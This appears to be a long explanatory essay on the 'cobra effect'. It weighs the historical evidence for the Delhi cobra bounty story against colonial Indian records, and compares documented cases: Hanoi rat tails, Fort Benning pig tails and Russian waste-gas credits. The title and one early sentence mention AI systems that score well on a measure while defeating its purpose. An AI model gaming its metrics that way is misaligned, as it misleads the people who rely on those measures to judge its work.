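# The cobra effect: the story of the Delhi snake bounty, the evidence for it, and its use in explaining proxy gaming by AI

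## The story of the Delhi cobras and the reasoning behind it

The cobra effect occurs when a reward for reducing a problem leads people to produce more of it. The term comes from a story about colonial India in which the British paid for dead cobras in Delhi and some residents began farming them. Economists tell the story to teach how incentives go wrong, and writers on AI safety use it to explain how a system can score well on a measure while defeating the measure's purpose. Ayesha Le Breton, in *The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze* (2024), and others have pointed out that there is little evidence that any of the story is true, but the reasoning does not depend on the history.

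In the usual version of the story, British officials decide that Delhi has too many cobras and offer a fixed bounty for each one killed. People hunt the snakes, and for a while the city gets safer. Then some residents realize that captive-bred cobras earn the same bounty as wild ones, and they start breeding them. The officials find out and cancel the bounty. The breeders can no longer get paid for their snakes, so they release them, and Delhi ends up with more cobras than it had before the bounty.

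### Who told it, and how the versions differ

The German economist Horst Siebert, then president of the Kiel Institute for World Economics, coined the term "cobra effect" in *Der Kobra-Effekt* (2001), a book about how to avoid wrong turns in economic policy. Angela Heissenberger (2013) recounts in a magazine article, also titled *Der Kobra-Effekt*, that he was criticising the German welfare state. The authorities deducted even the smallest wage from a claimant's benefits, so an unemployed parent with few qualifications could take a job and end up with less money.

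Heissenberger's own retelling of the anecdote includes a British governor, a bounty, breeding and a release, but doesn't name a city. *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, by the Indian snake-rescue organisation Friends of Snakes Society, criticises Siebert for repeating the tale without checking historical records. Neither account quotes Siebert's version, so they don't show whether he placed the snakes in Delhi, whether his breeders released them, or where he got the story.

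The idea is much older than the book. Mark Twain, who died in 1910, wrote in his autobiography that his wife once offered a bounty on flies at their house in Hartford, and that the children saw a chance to get rich quickly. Twain added that any government could have told her that the way to get more snakes in India is to pay for their scalps, because then "every patriot goes to raising them."

Vikas Mehrotra, a finance professor at the University of Alberta, told a version of the story on Freakonomics Radio's *The Cobra Effect* (2012) that includes both Delhi and the release of the cobras. He gave no date or source and was vague about who had been in charge ("the British governor, or whoever"). Other versions, including the one in David Lucas and Caleb Fuller's *Bounties, Grants, and Market-Making Entrepreneurship* (2018), differ from his in the details.

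| Version | Place | What people hand in | Early success | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehrotra on Freakonomics | Delhi | Skins | None mentioned | Release; cobra problem worse "by a few orders of magnitude" |
| Heissenberger | India | Dead snakes | None; people breed instead of hunting | Release; a worse plague than ever |
| Lucas and Fuller | Delhi | Tails | Yes | Release; a dramatic increase |
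| Le Breton | Delhi | Dead cobras | Yes, briefly | Release onto the streets |

Some of the differences between versions are harmless, but it matters whether the bounty worked at first. If people hunted wild cobras before they began breeding them, the bounty did some good before it went wrong. In Heissenberger's version they went straight to breeding, so the bounty was never paid for a wild cobra.

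### Goal, proxy and token

Economists class the cobra effect as a kind of perverse incentive, a reward that encourages behaviour contrary to its designer's purpose, but people use the term much more broadly. Siebert's benefit rules, for example, involve no bounty. *Freakonomics* includes Mexico City's rule that kept cars off the road on certain days according to their licence plates. Many drivers bought a second car, often an older and less efficient one, and total driving went up. The economist Bibek Debroy, in The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019), complains that people use the expression "indiscriminately".

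The cobra story differs from benefit rules and driving bans because somebody pays by the piece. The officials' goal is to have fewer wild cobras. Wild cobras hide, so nobody can count them, and the officials instead count the dead cobras that people hand in. This measurable stand-in for the goal is a proxy. The object people hand in for payment, whether a skin or a tail, is the token.

The number of skins is a decent proxy at first. While nobody has a reason to keep cobras, a skin almost certainly comes from a wild snake, so 100 skins mean 100 fewer snakes in the fields. The payment weakens that link because people now want skins and have no particular reason to care where they come from, and a skin doesn't prove that the snake was ever wild.

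The British economist Charles Goodhart described the general pattern in a 1975 article on monetary policy, writing that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In the Delhi story, the regularity is the link between the number of skins handed in and the number of wild cobras killed. Goodhart's law is now better known in a short form that the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern used in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The short form is more sweeping, since Goodhart wrote only of a tendency. The number of cobras left in Delhi doesn't follow from either version, because a measure can go bad while the thing it used to measure improves, gets worse or stays the same.

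### Three claims in one story

The story runs together three claims:

- People bred cobras for the reward.
- The number of tokens stopped tracking the goal.
- Delhi had more wild cobras at the end than at the start.

None of these follows from another, and an example with invented numbers makes this easier to see. Suppose Delhi has 1,000 wild cobras, and ignore natural births and deaths. Hunters kill 100, and breeders raise and kill another 400. The officials pay bounties on all 500, so anyone reading their ledger would conclude that half of Delhi's cobras were gone, but 900 remain in the wild. When the officials cancel the bounty, the breeders release the 300 snakes still in their cages, and the wild population rises to 1,200.

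In general terms, let W be the number of wild cobras at the start, H the number hunted, B the number bred and handed in, and R the number released:

Bounties paid = H + B

Wild cobras at the end = W − H + R

B appears only in the first line. The 400 snakes that breeders raised and killed cost the treasury 400 bounties but did not change the wild population. If the breeders had raised 4,000, the wild population on the day before the cancellation would still have been 900. A bred snake adds to the wild population only if it escapes or someone releases it, and Delhi ends up with more wild cobras than it started with only if R is larger than H. In the example, this means more than 100 bred snakes have to escape or be released.

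The count can also be misleading when nobody breeds snakes. People could bring in skins from another district, or from snakes that died years earlier. Heissenberger describes how the palaeoanthropologist Ralph von Koenigswald, who was collecting the remains of early humans on Java, paid villagers for each fragment and then found that they were smashing the bones to have more pieces to sell. This produced more pieces but no new fossils, so the number of pieces was no longer a good measure of what he was getting.

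The count can stay roughly accurate despite breeding if few people breed cobras, or if the clerk can recognise farmed snakes and refuses to pay for them. The wild population can also grow even if every skin comes from a wild cobra. More rats, for example, would presumably mean more of the snakes that eat them. In that case, the bounty may have limited the increase rather than caused it.

Calling the outcome "worse" requires a comparison. Suppose that the hunters in the example would have killed 300 cobras if they couldn't breed them, instead of stopping at 100. Breeding then leaves Delhi with 900 wild cobras instead of 700, before any captive cobras are released. That is still fewer than the 1,000 it had before the bounty. Whether the bounty failed therefore depends on which number is used for comparison, and on how much the bounty cost.

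Mehrotra's ending requires far more snakes than this. Even two orders of magnitude is a hundredfold increase. For the number of wild cobras to go from 900 to 100,000, the breeders would have to be holding about 99,000 live cobras when the payments stopped.

The release is also the step with the weakest motive. Mehrotra argues that breeders can do nothing else with an animal that has no market. But a breeder who has been killing cobras for months could kill the remaining ones too, and the neighbours would probably prefer that. A breeder might still release them if opening the cages were quicker, or to get rid of the evidence. But this is a guess about behaviour, whereas the breeding follows from the prices. The figure of 1,200 also assumes that every released snake survives.

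### When breeding pays

Breeding cobras is profitable when the bounty exceeds the cost of rearing a snake to a size the officials accept, plus the expected loss from being caught (the chance of being caught multiplied by what the breeder would then lose). Breeding replaces hunting when it is also the cheaper way to collect the bounty.

In the invented example, the bounty might be 8 coins. Rearing a cobra costs 4 coins and the risk of discovery is worth another 1, so a breeder gains 3 coins a snake. Catching a wild cobra takes 3 coins' worth of time and danger, which leaves a hunter 5, so people hunt. But the first hundred snakes are the easiest to catch. Once each further cobra takes 6 coins' worth of searching, a hunter gains only 2 and has a reason to switch to breeding. As hunting makes wild cobras scarce, breeding becomes the more profitable choice, which would explain why early success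 comes before breeding in some versions of the story. If an official notices fewer skins coming in and raises the bounty to 10 coins, hunters and breeders both gain 2 more coins a snake, so breeding remains more profitable.

*The Cobra Effect Redesigned (Examples & Antidotes)*, a post on the blog Unintended Consequences, suggests setting the bounty below the cost of raising a cobra to maturity, so that only wild snakes are worth killing. It also suggests running the scheme for a month at a time, at unpredictable intervals, so that people cannot time their breeding to match. Both ideas assume that people cannot bring in snakes from another region.

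Another limit of the low price is that it works only while hunting is cheaper than rearing. At a bounty of 4 coins, nobody in the example breeds cobras, and hunters still make a coin on each easy snake. When the easy ones are gone, nobody hunts either, and 900 cobras remain. Steven Levitt, the economist who co-wrote *Freakonomics*, gave the more general advice on the programme that people should think through how a scheme might be beaten before starting it, and keep it simple because complicated rules leave more openings. The advice is sound enough, but keeping a scheme simple does not rule out breeding, since a flat payment per dead snake is already about as simple as a scheme can get.

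If rearing a cobra cost more than the bounty, people had a financial reason to hunt cobras but not to breed them. Sir Joseph Fayrer, a senior medical official at the India Office in London, thought rearing them would cost too much. In an 1891 note that Friends of Snakes Society reproduce, he argued that "it would never pay to breed poisonous snakes", given how long they take to grow. Fayrer favoured rewards and was answering people who objected to them, so he wasn't impartial, but his objection is still relevant.

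Even when prices are favourable, somebody has to think of breeding cobras. Levitt doubted he would have thought of it himself, but hoped he would have been quick to buy a male and four or five females from a neighbour who had. On that view, one person with the idea is enough to start a trade, because others will copy it.

Lucas and Fuller build their argument around that person. They write that ordinary price theory explains why a subsidy raises output, but not how a market comes into being where none existed. Nobody traded cobras before the bounty. By paying for them, the state gave them a price, entrepreneurs looked for ways to supply them, and their success undermined the policy. Lucas and Fuller draw on the Austrian-school economist Israel Kirzner, who argued that regulation creates new and not necessarily desirable opportunities for people to discover. They apply the idea to five cases,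 including rat tails in Hanoi, a trade in human spit in South Africa that arose around tuberculosis policy, and a market in the remains of dead soldiers in Southeast Asia.

Lucas and Fuller chose these cases to illustrate the mechanism, so the cases cannot show how often bounties go this way. They also do not claim that the mechanism explains every unintended consequence, and it explains only part of the cobra story. A new market for tokens explains why people breed cobras and why the count no longer means much. The extra cobras at the end of the story depend on what breeders do with live snakes after the price falls to zero, which a theory of how markets begin does little to explain.

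## What the records of British India say about snake breeding

British officials in India paid bounties for killing snakes, including more than a million in one year, and for decades they heard that people were breeding snakes for the money. The Friends of Snakes Society has collected many of the references to breeding from newspapers and government files. The society campaigns for snakes and wants economists to drop the term "cobra effect", so its conclusions need checking against what each original writer claimed to know. Most of those writers were repeating an allegation or predicting what people would do, and very few described anything that anyone had seen.

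### The Madras bounty and the first rumours

In 1872 the Madras Presidency, a province covering much of southern India, began paying two annas, or threepence, for every poisonous snake killed. People handed in 74 snakes that March and 425,057 the following March. Over the year the government paid £15,728 for more than 1.25 million snakes. The total paid fits the rate, but the officials who counted the dead snakes could not tell where they had come from.

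Breeding is a poor explanation for this suspicious-looking jump. It seems more likely that more people had heard about the bounty. Fayrer wrote in *On Serpent-Worship and on the Venomous Snakes of India* (1892) that a cobra lays twenty to thirty eggs. At that rate, breeders would have needed more than 14,000 clutches to supply the snakes handed in during March 1873 alone, about a year after the bounty began.

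On 28 May 1873 the Madras government halved the reward to one anna and limited it to cobras. The Morning Advertiser, a London newspaper, reported the change that September and added, "It was alleged that some of the natives used to breed cobras". This is the earliest reference that the society quotes, and the newspaper did not name an accuser, a place or a culprit. The writer gave the allegation little weight. He thought the government had decided that snake-killing was too expensive, and he pointed out that with so much uncultivated scrub, people could catch an almost unlimited number of snakes.

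The society concludes that the government was worried about money, not fraud. The press report alone can't settle that, but the terms of the order support the society's conclusion. The order stopped payments for every poisonous snake except cobras, which a government that believed people were farming cobras would hardly have done. Cobra breeders, if there were any, could still sell their snakes. Six days before the order, a minister answered a question in the British Parliament about killing snakes in India. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he reported 14,529 deaths from snakebite in 1869 and did not mention breeding.

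An Indian newspaper called Bengal's first attempt at a cobra bounty an "almost complete failure" in December 1874, and most divisions reported no cobras. The reward was two annas, about what a labourer earned in a day, for dangerous and uncertain work, and in Howrah people had to bring the cobras in alive. Two years later the Driffield Times, an English local paper, reported that people in Bengal had killed 82,391 cobras in 1875. It also repeated what it called an insinuation that nine-tenths of them came from back yards.

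That would mean people reared more than 74,000 cobras at home in a year. The society's simpler explanation for the rise is that the 1874 trial ran for six months outside the snake season. The larger catch is therefore not evidence of breeding, though it doesn't rule it out.

In April 1877 the government of Bombay considered whether higher rewards would reduce deaths from snakebite. People had destroyed 140,828 snakes in the district of Ratnagiri in the previous year and 9,980 in neighbouring Satara, yet snakes were still killing far more people than other animals were. The government decided against raising the rewards because this would be "simply to put a premium on breeding them". It cited no inquiry and named no one who had bred snakes. Its prediction followed the reasoning behind the cobra effect, 124 years before Siebert's book.

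### The naturalists' reply of 1887

Ten years later the Bombay government asked the Bombay Natural History Society about rumours that people in Satara and Ratnagiri frequently bred snakes for the reward. The society printed part of its answer in its journal as *Snake-Breeding for the Government Reward* (1887). H. M. Phipson, the honorary secretary, called the idea "highly improbable" and said that a Mr Vidal agreed with him. This was presumably G. W. Vidal, the civil servant who wrote most of the chapter on natural resources and animals in the Maharashtra State Gazetteers' *Ratnagiri and Savantvadi* and would have known the area well.

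Phipson discussed the four poisonous snakes that mattered in the two districts. As far as he knew, the cobra had "never been known to breed in confinement". Russell's viper and the saw-scaled viper bear live young, and he doubted that anyone could breed them without a carefully built snake house. The krait was uncommon there.

He then suggested how the rumours had started. People who worked in the jungle often picked up snakes' eggs and kept them until they hatched, to claim the reward if the young turned out to be poisonous. Some people might also have caught pregnant saw-scaled vipers and kept them briefly to claim for the young. Phipson saw little or no harm in keeping the vipers, and he thought the government should encourage people to keep the eggs.

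This comes quite close to the story. People were keeping snake eggs at home because of a bounty. It paid nothing for smashing a clutch of 25 eggs, but could pay 25 rewards if they were left to hatch. The official count would also have become harder to interpret, because killing 25 hatchlings protects people less than killing 25 adult cobras. Many of the hatchlings would have died in the wild before they were big enough to threaten anyone.

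But nobody was producing extra snakes. The eggs and pregnant vipers all came from the wild, so killing the young reduced the wild population. In the earlier equations, these snakes count towards H, the number hunted, not B, the number bred. Phipson did not mention anyone releasing snakes, and someone waiting for eggs to hatch would have had at most a clutch or two to release.

Friends of Snakes Society overstate the reply when they call it "unequivocal" and describe it as the result of an expert investigation. Phipson gave an informed opinion, but he did not say that he or Vidal had questioned anyone or searched for breeders, and he said only that the rumours "probably" came from egg-collecting. The naturalists evidently considered the question open, since the journal followed his letter with a comment that district officers often mentioned such rumours and that "the sooner the truth is ascertained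 the better." Friends of Snakes Society leave out this comment.

### Would breeding have paid?

In a note of November 1891, Fayrer objected that breeding snakes would never pay. He wrote that he was urging the point "again", and the government in Calcutta sent copies of the note to the provinces. This too was a prediction, and he gave no prices. He reasoned that snakes take a long time to reach full size, but if Phipson was right, people were claiming bounties for snakes that had only just hatched. Breeders paid for hatchlings would have avoided most of the cost of rearing. At two annas each, twenty young cobras would have earned them nearly three weeks' wages in Bengal. Phipson's doubt about whether cobras would breed in captivity at all is a better objection.

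The official returns in Fayrer's 1892 paper allow a rough check on whether breeders supplied a large share of the snakes. If they did, the provinces that paid the highest bounties should, other things being equal, have received the most snakes.

| Province, 1890 | Snakes destroyed | Rewards (rupees) | Average per snake (annas) | Human deaths from snakebite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombay | 406,092 | 7,136 | 0.3 | 1,075 |
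| Bengal | 41,115 | 3,742 | 1.5 | 10,534 |
| North-West Provinces and Oudh | 24,083 | 2,902 | 1.9 | 5,798 |
| Punjab | 29,941 | 4,313 | 2.3 | 834 |
| Central Provinces | 1,554 | 565 | 5.8 | 1,041 |
| Madras | 0 | 0 | – | 1,424 |

The averages come from dividing the rewards by the number of snakes, at 16 annas to the rupee. Bombay paid the least per snake and received about four-fifths of all the snakes destroyed in India. The Central Provinces paid about twenty times as much per snake and received very few. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of price, because the saw-scaled viper was very common in Ratnagiri and a government paying for hundreds of thousands of snakes has a reason to keep the rate low. Still, the pattern looks more like people killing snakes that were easy to find than like people breeding them where the reward was higher.

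Fayrer defended his view in person when he read the paper in March 1892. W. B. Beatson, a surgeon-general who had spent thirty years in India, told the meeting he believed rewards led people to keep and breed snakes. Fayrer answered, "That would not pay." Beatson replied, "I have heard that it has been done", and mentioned a story he thought he had read about an official who had more dead snakes than he could get rid of. Beatson's evidence was hearsay, and the official would have been just as likely to have too many dead snakes if people had hunted them instead of breeding them.

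Fayrer was more concerned that officials were wasting money on harmless snakes. In an 1878 paper he had also described officials who falsified records or paid inflated claims for other wild animals.

### The claims after 1900

The most definite statement that people bred snakes comes from the American journalist William Eleroy Curtis, and the account by Friends of Snakes Society does not include it. His book *Modern India* collects letters he wrote for a Chicago newspaper in the winter of 1903–04. In the chapter *About Snakes and Tigers*, he wrote that payments for killing snakes and wild animals had fallen in 1901–02 because of "the discovery that certain enterprising persons" were breeding snakes for the reward. He added that claimants would now have to show that their snakes had been wild.

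Curtis presented this as something the authorities had found out, which makes it more than a rumour. He had also obtained official statistics in Calcutta, so an official may well have told him. But he didn't identify his source for the breeding, or name a province, a breeder or a court case. His figures are also inconsistent. At the reward he reported of one dollar a snake skin, the 69,668 snakes he said were destroyed would have cost more than twice the $33,270 he gave as the total for all animals.

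In 1907 a member of Parliament named Rees asked the government to consider ending the rewards because they encouraged snake charmers to breed poisonous snakes. He stated this as a fact but gave no example. John Morley, the minister responsible for India, neither confirmed nor denied it (Hansard, 1907). He replied that local governments could offer rewards if they wished and that the whole of India usually spent no more than £200 a year on them. In 1890 the rewards had cost 19,004 rupees, well over £1,000. Either stricter rules after a fraud or a wish to save money could explain the fall in spending.

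### Delhi and the missing evidence

None of these documents concerns Delhi, which was then in the province of Punjab. Punjab paid for dead snakes, and in 1878 Fayrer gave the rate as two annas. The number destroyed there fell from 68,501 in 1889 to 29,941 in 1890, while deaths from snakebite fell from 915 to 834. Nothing in these totals suggests that the city of Delhi ran its own scheme, but they cover a large province and would not reveal one. The blogger at Unintended Consequences looked for original documents on the Delhi story, found none and asked readers to send any they knew of.

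No one in these documents, which date from 1873 to 1907, describes breeders releasing their snakes. The closest thing to a test of that part of the story is the record from Madras. The province paid for more than 1.25 million snakes in the first year of its bounty, only 340 in 1889 and none in 1890. In 1890 it also had one of the lowest death rates from snakebite in India, at about one person in 25,000. These figures don't fit a province overrun with released cobras. They can't show that snakes became rarer, though, because there are no figures from before the bounty, and Rees complained that village registrars attributed unexplained deaths to snakebite.

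Nobody can rule out that some families raised a few snakes behind the house, since this would have left no trace in the files. Large-scale breeding would more likely have been recorded. District officers had every reason to report a breeder, since proving fraud would have saved the government money, yet they kept reporting only rumours. Friends of Snakes Society found no record of a prosecution. Even critics of the rewards did not always mention breeding. *The Destructiveness of the Wild Beasts in India* (The Spectator, 1889) says the rewards had not reduced deaths, but attributes this to the abundance of snakes and people's reluctance to kill them.

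The Delhi story requires much more than a few home breeders: a bounty in the city, enough farms to matter, a cancellation and a mass release. Any of these should have left some paperwork. Friends of Snakes Society conclude that the story "almost certainly never happened", which seems fair for Delhi. But it would be too strong to say that nobody in India ever bred a snake for a reward, especially given what Curtis wrote.

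### A rumour and a stereotype

By the time Rees spoke, the rumour had appeared in London and Yorkshire newspapers, a Bombay government resolution, a learned society's meeting and an American travel book. Mark Twain similarly remarked that a bounty is the way to get more snakes in India, but this isn't evidence about India. In the same sentence he said that bounties would increase wolves in America and rabbits in Australia, so he was joking about governments in general. The usual modern version sets the story in Delhi and says the snakes were released. It is not clear who added these details.

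Friends of Snakes Society also objects that the story caricatures Indians as "cunning opportunists". The Driffield Times supports this objection, since it attributed the breeding to "the wily Hindoo". Le Breton similarly asks what the story's popularity reveals about the people who choose to believe it. The society also argues that the rumour came from colonial imagination, because nobody accused Indians of breeding tigers or wolves, for which there were rewards too. This argument is weaker, because tigers are harder to keep behind a house than snakes, a difference Curtis joked about. Some of the people who rejected the rumour, including Phipson and Fayrer, also belonged to the colonial establishment.

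People usually reply that the story can teach something even if it is false. A Learning Day's *The Cobra effect* (2021), a blog post, concedes that the story may not be true but calls it "a great reminder of the power of perverse incentives". This is reasonable up to a point, since the logic doesn't depend on the history. But an invented case can't show that people behave this way, or how often, and teachers who present it as history are claiming that it does. The reply also doesn't answer the complaint about the stereotype, because a teacher who only needs an example can use a better documented one, such as the rat bounty in Hanoi.

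## Bounties and payments observed in practice: rats in Hanoi, pigs in Georgia, waste gas in Russia

In 1902 the French authorities in Hanoi paid one cent for every rat's tail, so some residents began farming rats. Michael Vann, a historian at Sacramento State University, came across the episode in 1995 and spent more than two decades reconstructing it. He had official tallies of dead rats and reports of rat farms that officials had found. This evidence is better than the rumours about snake breeding in India, though it also has gaps.

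### Sewers, plague and the hired rat catchers

The French seized Hanoi in the 1880s and then began rebuilding it. Vann told Ivan Franceschini in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, a 2020 interview, that the French put in modern sewers in the 1890s and that their villas got running water and flush toilets. The Old Quarter, where most of the Vietnamese and Chinese residents lived, had little more than gutters. Brown rats, which seem to have come from China on ships and trains, settled in the new sewers. Some climbed the pipes and came out of French toilets.

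A plague epidemic had spread from Yunnan in southern China to Hong Kong and then to India, and French researchers had recently worked out that rat fleas carried the disease. Officials in Hanoi wanted to reduce the number of rats to keep plague out. The number of live rats was therefore a proxy for the danger of plague, and the number of dead rats was a proxy for the number of live ones.

The city hired Vietnamese men to kill the rats in the sewers. They worked in the dark, moving through human waste to hunt animals that might be carrying plague. On 9 June 1902 the senior French official in Tonkin (northern Vietnam) reported that French residents were complaining about filthy rat catchers climbing out of manholes with their catch. In July a Dr Serez reported that the men were striking for higher wages.

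Vann's first evidence was a file in the French colonial archives in Aix-en-Provence on the destruction of animals in Hanoi. It held 100 to 120 printed sheets giving the number of rats killed each day in two of the city's districts, from about April to July 1902. In Marc Jason Gilbert's *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (2018), Vann recalled that the daily count was 500 on the first day and 700 on the second. By 19 May it had reached 7,442.

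Accounts differ on the peak daily count. On Freakonomics, Vann read from his spreadsheet that it was 20,114 rats on 12 June, but Saigoneer's *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre* gives 20,112 on 21 June. One is probably a miscopy of the other, since the figures are so close and the dates are easy to transpose. After the peak, the count fell to a few thousand a day, then a few hundred, then a few dozen. The last sheet reports no rats killed, and the file contains no explanation for the fall.

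### When the tail bounty began

The enormous June numbers in these sheets could be a sign that people were cheating the bounty only if the city was already paying for tails that month.

Franceschini dates the bounty to April 1902, after municipal workers had refused to go into the sewers. Vann says officials discovered the farms about three months into the bounty, which would be July by Franceschini's date. In that case, the count might have dropped to zero because the city had stopped paying.

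Freakonomics gives a different order of events. In its account, hired men killed the rats recorded on the sheets, and the city offered a bounty to everyone only after the supply of rats seemed endless. Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902* also places the public offer after the June peak.

The later date fits the other evidence better. The complaints of 9 June show that catchers were still working in the sewers around the time of the peak, and a strike in July would explain why the count then fell to nothing. If this is right, officials discovered the farms in the autumn, and the record of 20,000 rats in one day is a count of rats that hired men killed, or said they had killed, and not of tails. The two schemes could also have overlapped, and the sheets may then combine rats from both.

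Vann said on Freakonomics that the hired men were not noticeably reducing the rat population. The tallies alone can't show this, because a rising count could mean that rats were multiplying, that the city had hired more men, or that the men were getting better at the job. Vann has also cautioned that colonial statistics, including the daily count of dead rats, were often guesses.

### Tails without dead rats

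The city asked for tails because nobody wanted thousands of dead rats at city hall. This was sensible, particularly with plague around, but it made cheating much easier because a rat can survive losing its tail, while a cobra has to be killed for its skin. Vann describes three ways people took advantage of the scheme.

| Method | Effect on the number of rats in Hanoi | How the French found out, according to Vann |
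|---|---|---|
| Cutting off a wild rat's tail and letting it go | None; the rat can still breed | They saw rats without tails just outside the city |
| Farming rats for their tails | None, unless farmed rats escape or someone frees them | A health official came across a farm in a village on the edge of the city |
| Bringing rats or tails from elsewhere in Tonkin | None, unless live rats escape in the city | They later uncovered a smuggling network |

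With each of these methods, a person could collect a cent without removing a rat from Hanoi. The smuggling may still have done some good by reducing the number of rats in the countryside. Vann told Gilbert that the traffickers brought tails to Hanoi, but he told Franceschini that they brought in rats and other rodents. The difference matters because live animals could have carried infected fleas into the city that the bounty was supposed to protect.

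Rat farming would have earned money much sooner than cobra farming. A brown rat is pregnant for about three weeks and usually has several young, so someone starting with a few females could have had tails to sell within a couple of months. Fayrer's objection that snakes take too long to grow hardly applies to rats.

The reason for letting a rat go is less obvious. Vann told Franceschini that people cut off the tails and freed the rats "to breed more rats". But anyone in the city could catch the young, so the hunter who freed the mother might earn nothing from them. A farmer who kept her in a cage would get all her young and have no reason to free her. The tailless rats may have escaped from farms, or they may have been wild rats whose captors didn't bother to kill them.

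In his interviews, Vann doesn't name the document behind any of these discoveries, or say who the health official was, how many farms there were or how many rats they held. He told Gilbert that he filled out the story from a few other archival sources, some memoirs and medical records, in France and Hanoi. His book with the illustrator Liz Clarke reprints some of the colonial sources he used for the city's history, including the newspaper *L'Avenir du Tonkin* and a memoir by the settler Marius Borel, but he doesn't cite either of them in the interviews as evidence of rat farming.

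Even so, an official who walked into a rat farm is a much better witness than a newspaper repeating an allegation. The evidence calls for the same caution as in India, because it comes mainly from French sources and supports a familiar colonial picture of crafty locals. Vann instead sees the farms as a form of resistance, which showed how little control the French had over their own capital. Some farmers may have thought of it that way, but a person who only wanted the money would have done the same thing.

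### More tails, and an unknown number of rats

The Hanoi case supports two of the three claims in the cobra story. People very probably bred rats for the reward, and the number of tails stopped being a reliable guide to the number of rats killed. The second claim doesn't depend entirely on the rat farms, because cutting tails off live rats would also have made the count unreliable.

The third claim, that there were more rats at the end than at the start, is common in retellings but has no such support. Vann reports counts of dead rats and tails, but none of live rats. Freeing a captured wild rat does not change the population. As with the cobras, whether the population grew depends on whether more animals got loose than hunters killed, and nobody knows either number.

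We can't infer the number of rats in Hanoi from plague cases, because an outbreak also depends on whether infected rats and fleas arrive. Plague reportedly infected 159 people in the city in 1903 and killed 110 of them. Hanoi hosted an international exhibition in 1902 and 1903, and ships were bringing in cargo from all over the world. According to Vann, the French eventually decided that quarantining the sick, burning their belongings and seizing corpses worked better than killing rats. These measures angered the people subjected to them.

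Vann would like economists to rename the phenomenon. "I'm pushing for the rat effect, in lieu of the cobra effect," he said on Freakonomics. He is right that Hanoi is the better historical example of people farming a pest for a bounty. But the new name would share a problem with the old one if people took it to mean that the bounty had made the infestation worse.

### The pig bounty at Fort Benning

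Fort Benning, a US Army post in southwestern Georgia, tried a bounty on wild pigs in 2007, and this time researchers were also studying the live animals. The pigs were digging up land and damaging expensive training equipment. The post relaxed some rules on where and when people could hunt and offered $40 per tail. Hunters could leave the rest of the pig where it fell.

Rob Holtfreter, a doctoral student in wildlife sciences at Auburn University, was already working on pig control there. His team tracked pigs with GPS, trapped and killed them, and dissected them at the university. When the bounty started, the post asked him to find out whether it was working. He estimated that the post had about 1,000 pigs at the start. A year and a half later, hunters had reported killing well over 1,000, yet his tracking and trapping data showed the population was growing. On Freakonomics he described it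 as doubling.

Hunters had to hand in a form with each tail, giving the place and circumstances of the kill. Holtfreter didn't believe some of the forms because they listed more kills in small areas than he thought possible, including 30 pigs on a sandy hill where the army drove tanks. This suggests that some hunters lied about where their pigs came from, but they didn't necessarily buy the tails. They could instead have shot wild pigs outside the post and claimed them as Fort Benning's.

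Most of the evidence that people bought tails comes from what locals told Freakonomics. Jason Daffin, who ran a meat-processing business with his brother, said people occasionally called to ask for a tail. He also said people had wanted to take tails from domestic hogs, and even from the unborn young of pregnant sows. James Cureton, another processor, said people had offered to buy tails from a friend who had a pig farm. A piglet cost $5 or $10, so a buyer could make at least $30 on each one.

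Nobody admitted to selling or handing in such a tail. Mark Thornton, a biologist in the office that paid the bounties, said he had no record of it happening, and his colleague Gregory Brooks declined to comment. Most of the people Freakonomics spoke to had heard the rumours but did not think cheating was widespread.

Cheating isn't needed to explain the numbers either. If the population grew from 1,000 to 2,000 in eighteen months while hunters really killed 1,500 pigs, births would have had to exceed deaths from all other causes by 2,500. Wild sows commonly have litters of about five and can have more than one litter a year, so a well-fed population might produce that surplus, although many piglets die young. If 500 of the tails came from somewhere else, the required surplus falls to 2,000. That would be easier to reach, but the figures don't prove that any of the tails were false.

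The pigs were well fed. Southwestern Georgia was recovering from a drought, so there was more food in the woods, and the post gave hunters free bait to draw the pigs into the open. Hunters could fill a 40-gallon bucket with cafeteria leftovers, including steaks, butter and dinner rolls, which they dumped in long lines. Holtfreter said that a hunter might find 15 or 20 pigs at the food and shoot three or four. The others ate the bait and learned to run when they heard tyres on gravel.

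The bounty ended after three years and about $125,000 in payments, enough for some 3,100 tails. Hanoi leaves one of the three claims open, and Fort Benning offers some support for it, since Holtfreter found more pigs there during the bounty than before it. But the increase didn't come from people breeding wild pigs for the reward. Any trade in farm pigs' tails wouldn't have added pigs to the woods either, unless the farm pigs escaped.

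How much the scheme contributed to the growth is less clear. The end of the drought would have helped the pigs anyway, and Freakonomics reports no comparison with a similar area that had no bounty. Without the hunting, there might have been even more pigs. The bait is the best reason to think the scheme did harm, and it could have done so even if every hunter was honest. Each tail would then have come from a dead Fort Benning pig, but the number of tails would still have been a poor guide to how many pigs were left.

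### Credits for destroying waste gas

The clearest case of people producing more of something harmful because they were paid to get rid of it involves industrial waste gases. Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, an unwanted by-product and a powerful greenhouse gas. Some chemical plants also gave off sulphur hexafluoride (SF6) as waste. Under the accounting rules of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, a tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and a tonne of SF6 counted as 23,900.

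Under the treaty's Joint Implementation scheme, Russian plants could earn credits for destroying these gases instead of releasing them. They could sell the credits to buyers abroad, who used them to cover their own emissions. Destroying the gas cost far less than the credits could sell for. At a hypothetical price of €1 a credit, destroying a tonne of HFC-23 would earn €11,700, so a plant could profit from making extra waste and then burning it. It could do this without selling more refrigerant, because the amount of HFC-23 depends partly on how the operators run the process.

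Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia*, compared how much waste gas the plants generated before and after extra gas could earn them credits. Every Russian project of this kind increased its waste gas generation to unprecedented levels once the extra gas could earn credits. Before-and-after comparisons can mislead, as the drought at Fort Benning shows. Rising demand for a plant's main product would also produce more waste, but it is unlikely to have pushed every project to a record just as the extra gas became valuable.

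The Russian evidence supports the first claim more firmly than the Hanoi evidence does, because it includes production figures for the waste gas itself. It also supports the second claim, because credits were supposed to represent emissions that the plants had prevented, and a plant that makes gas in order to destroy it prevents no emissions.

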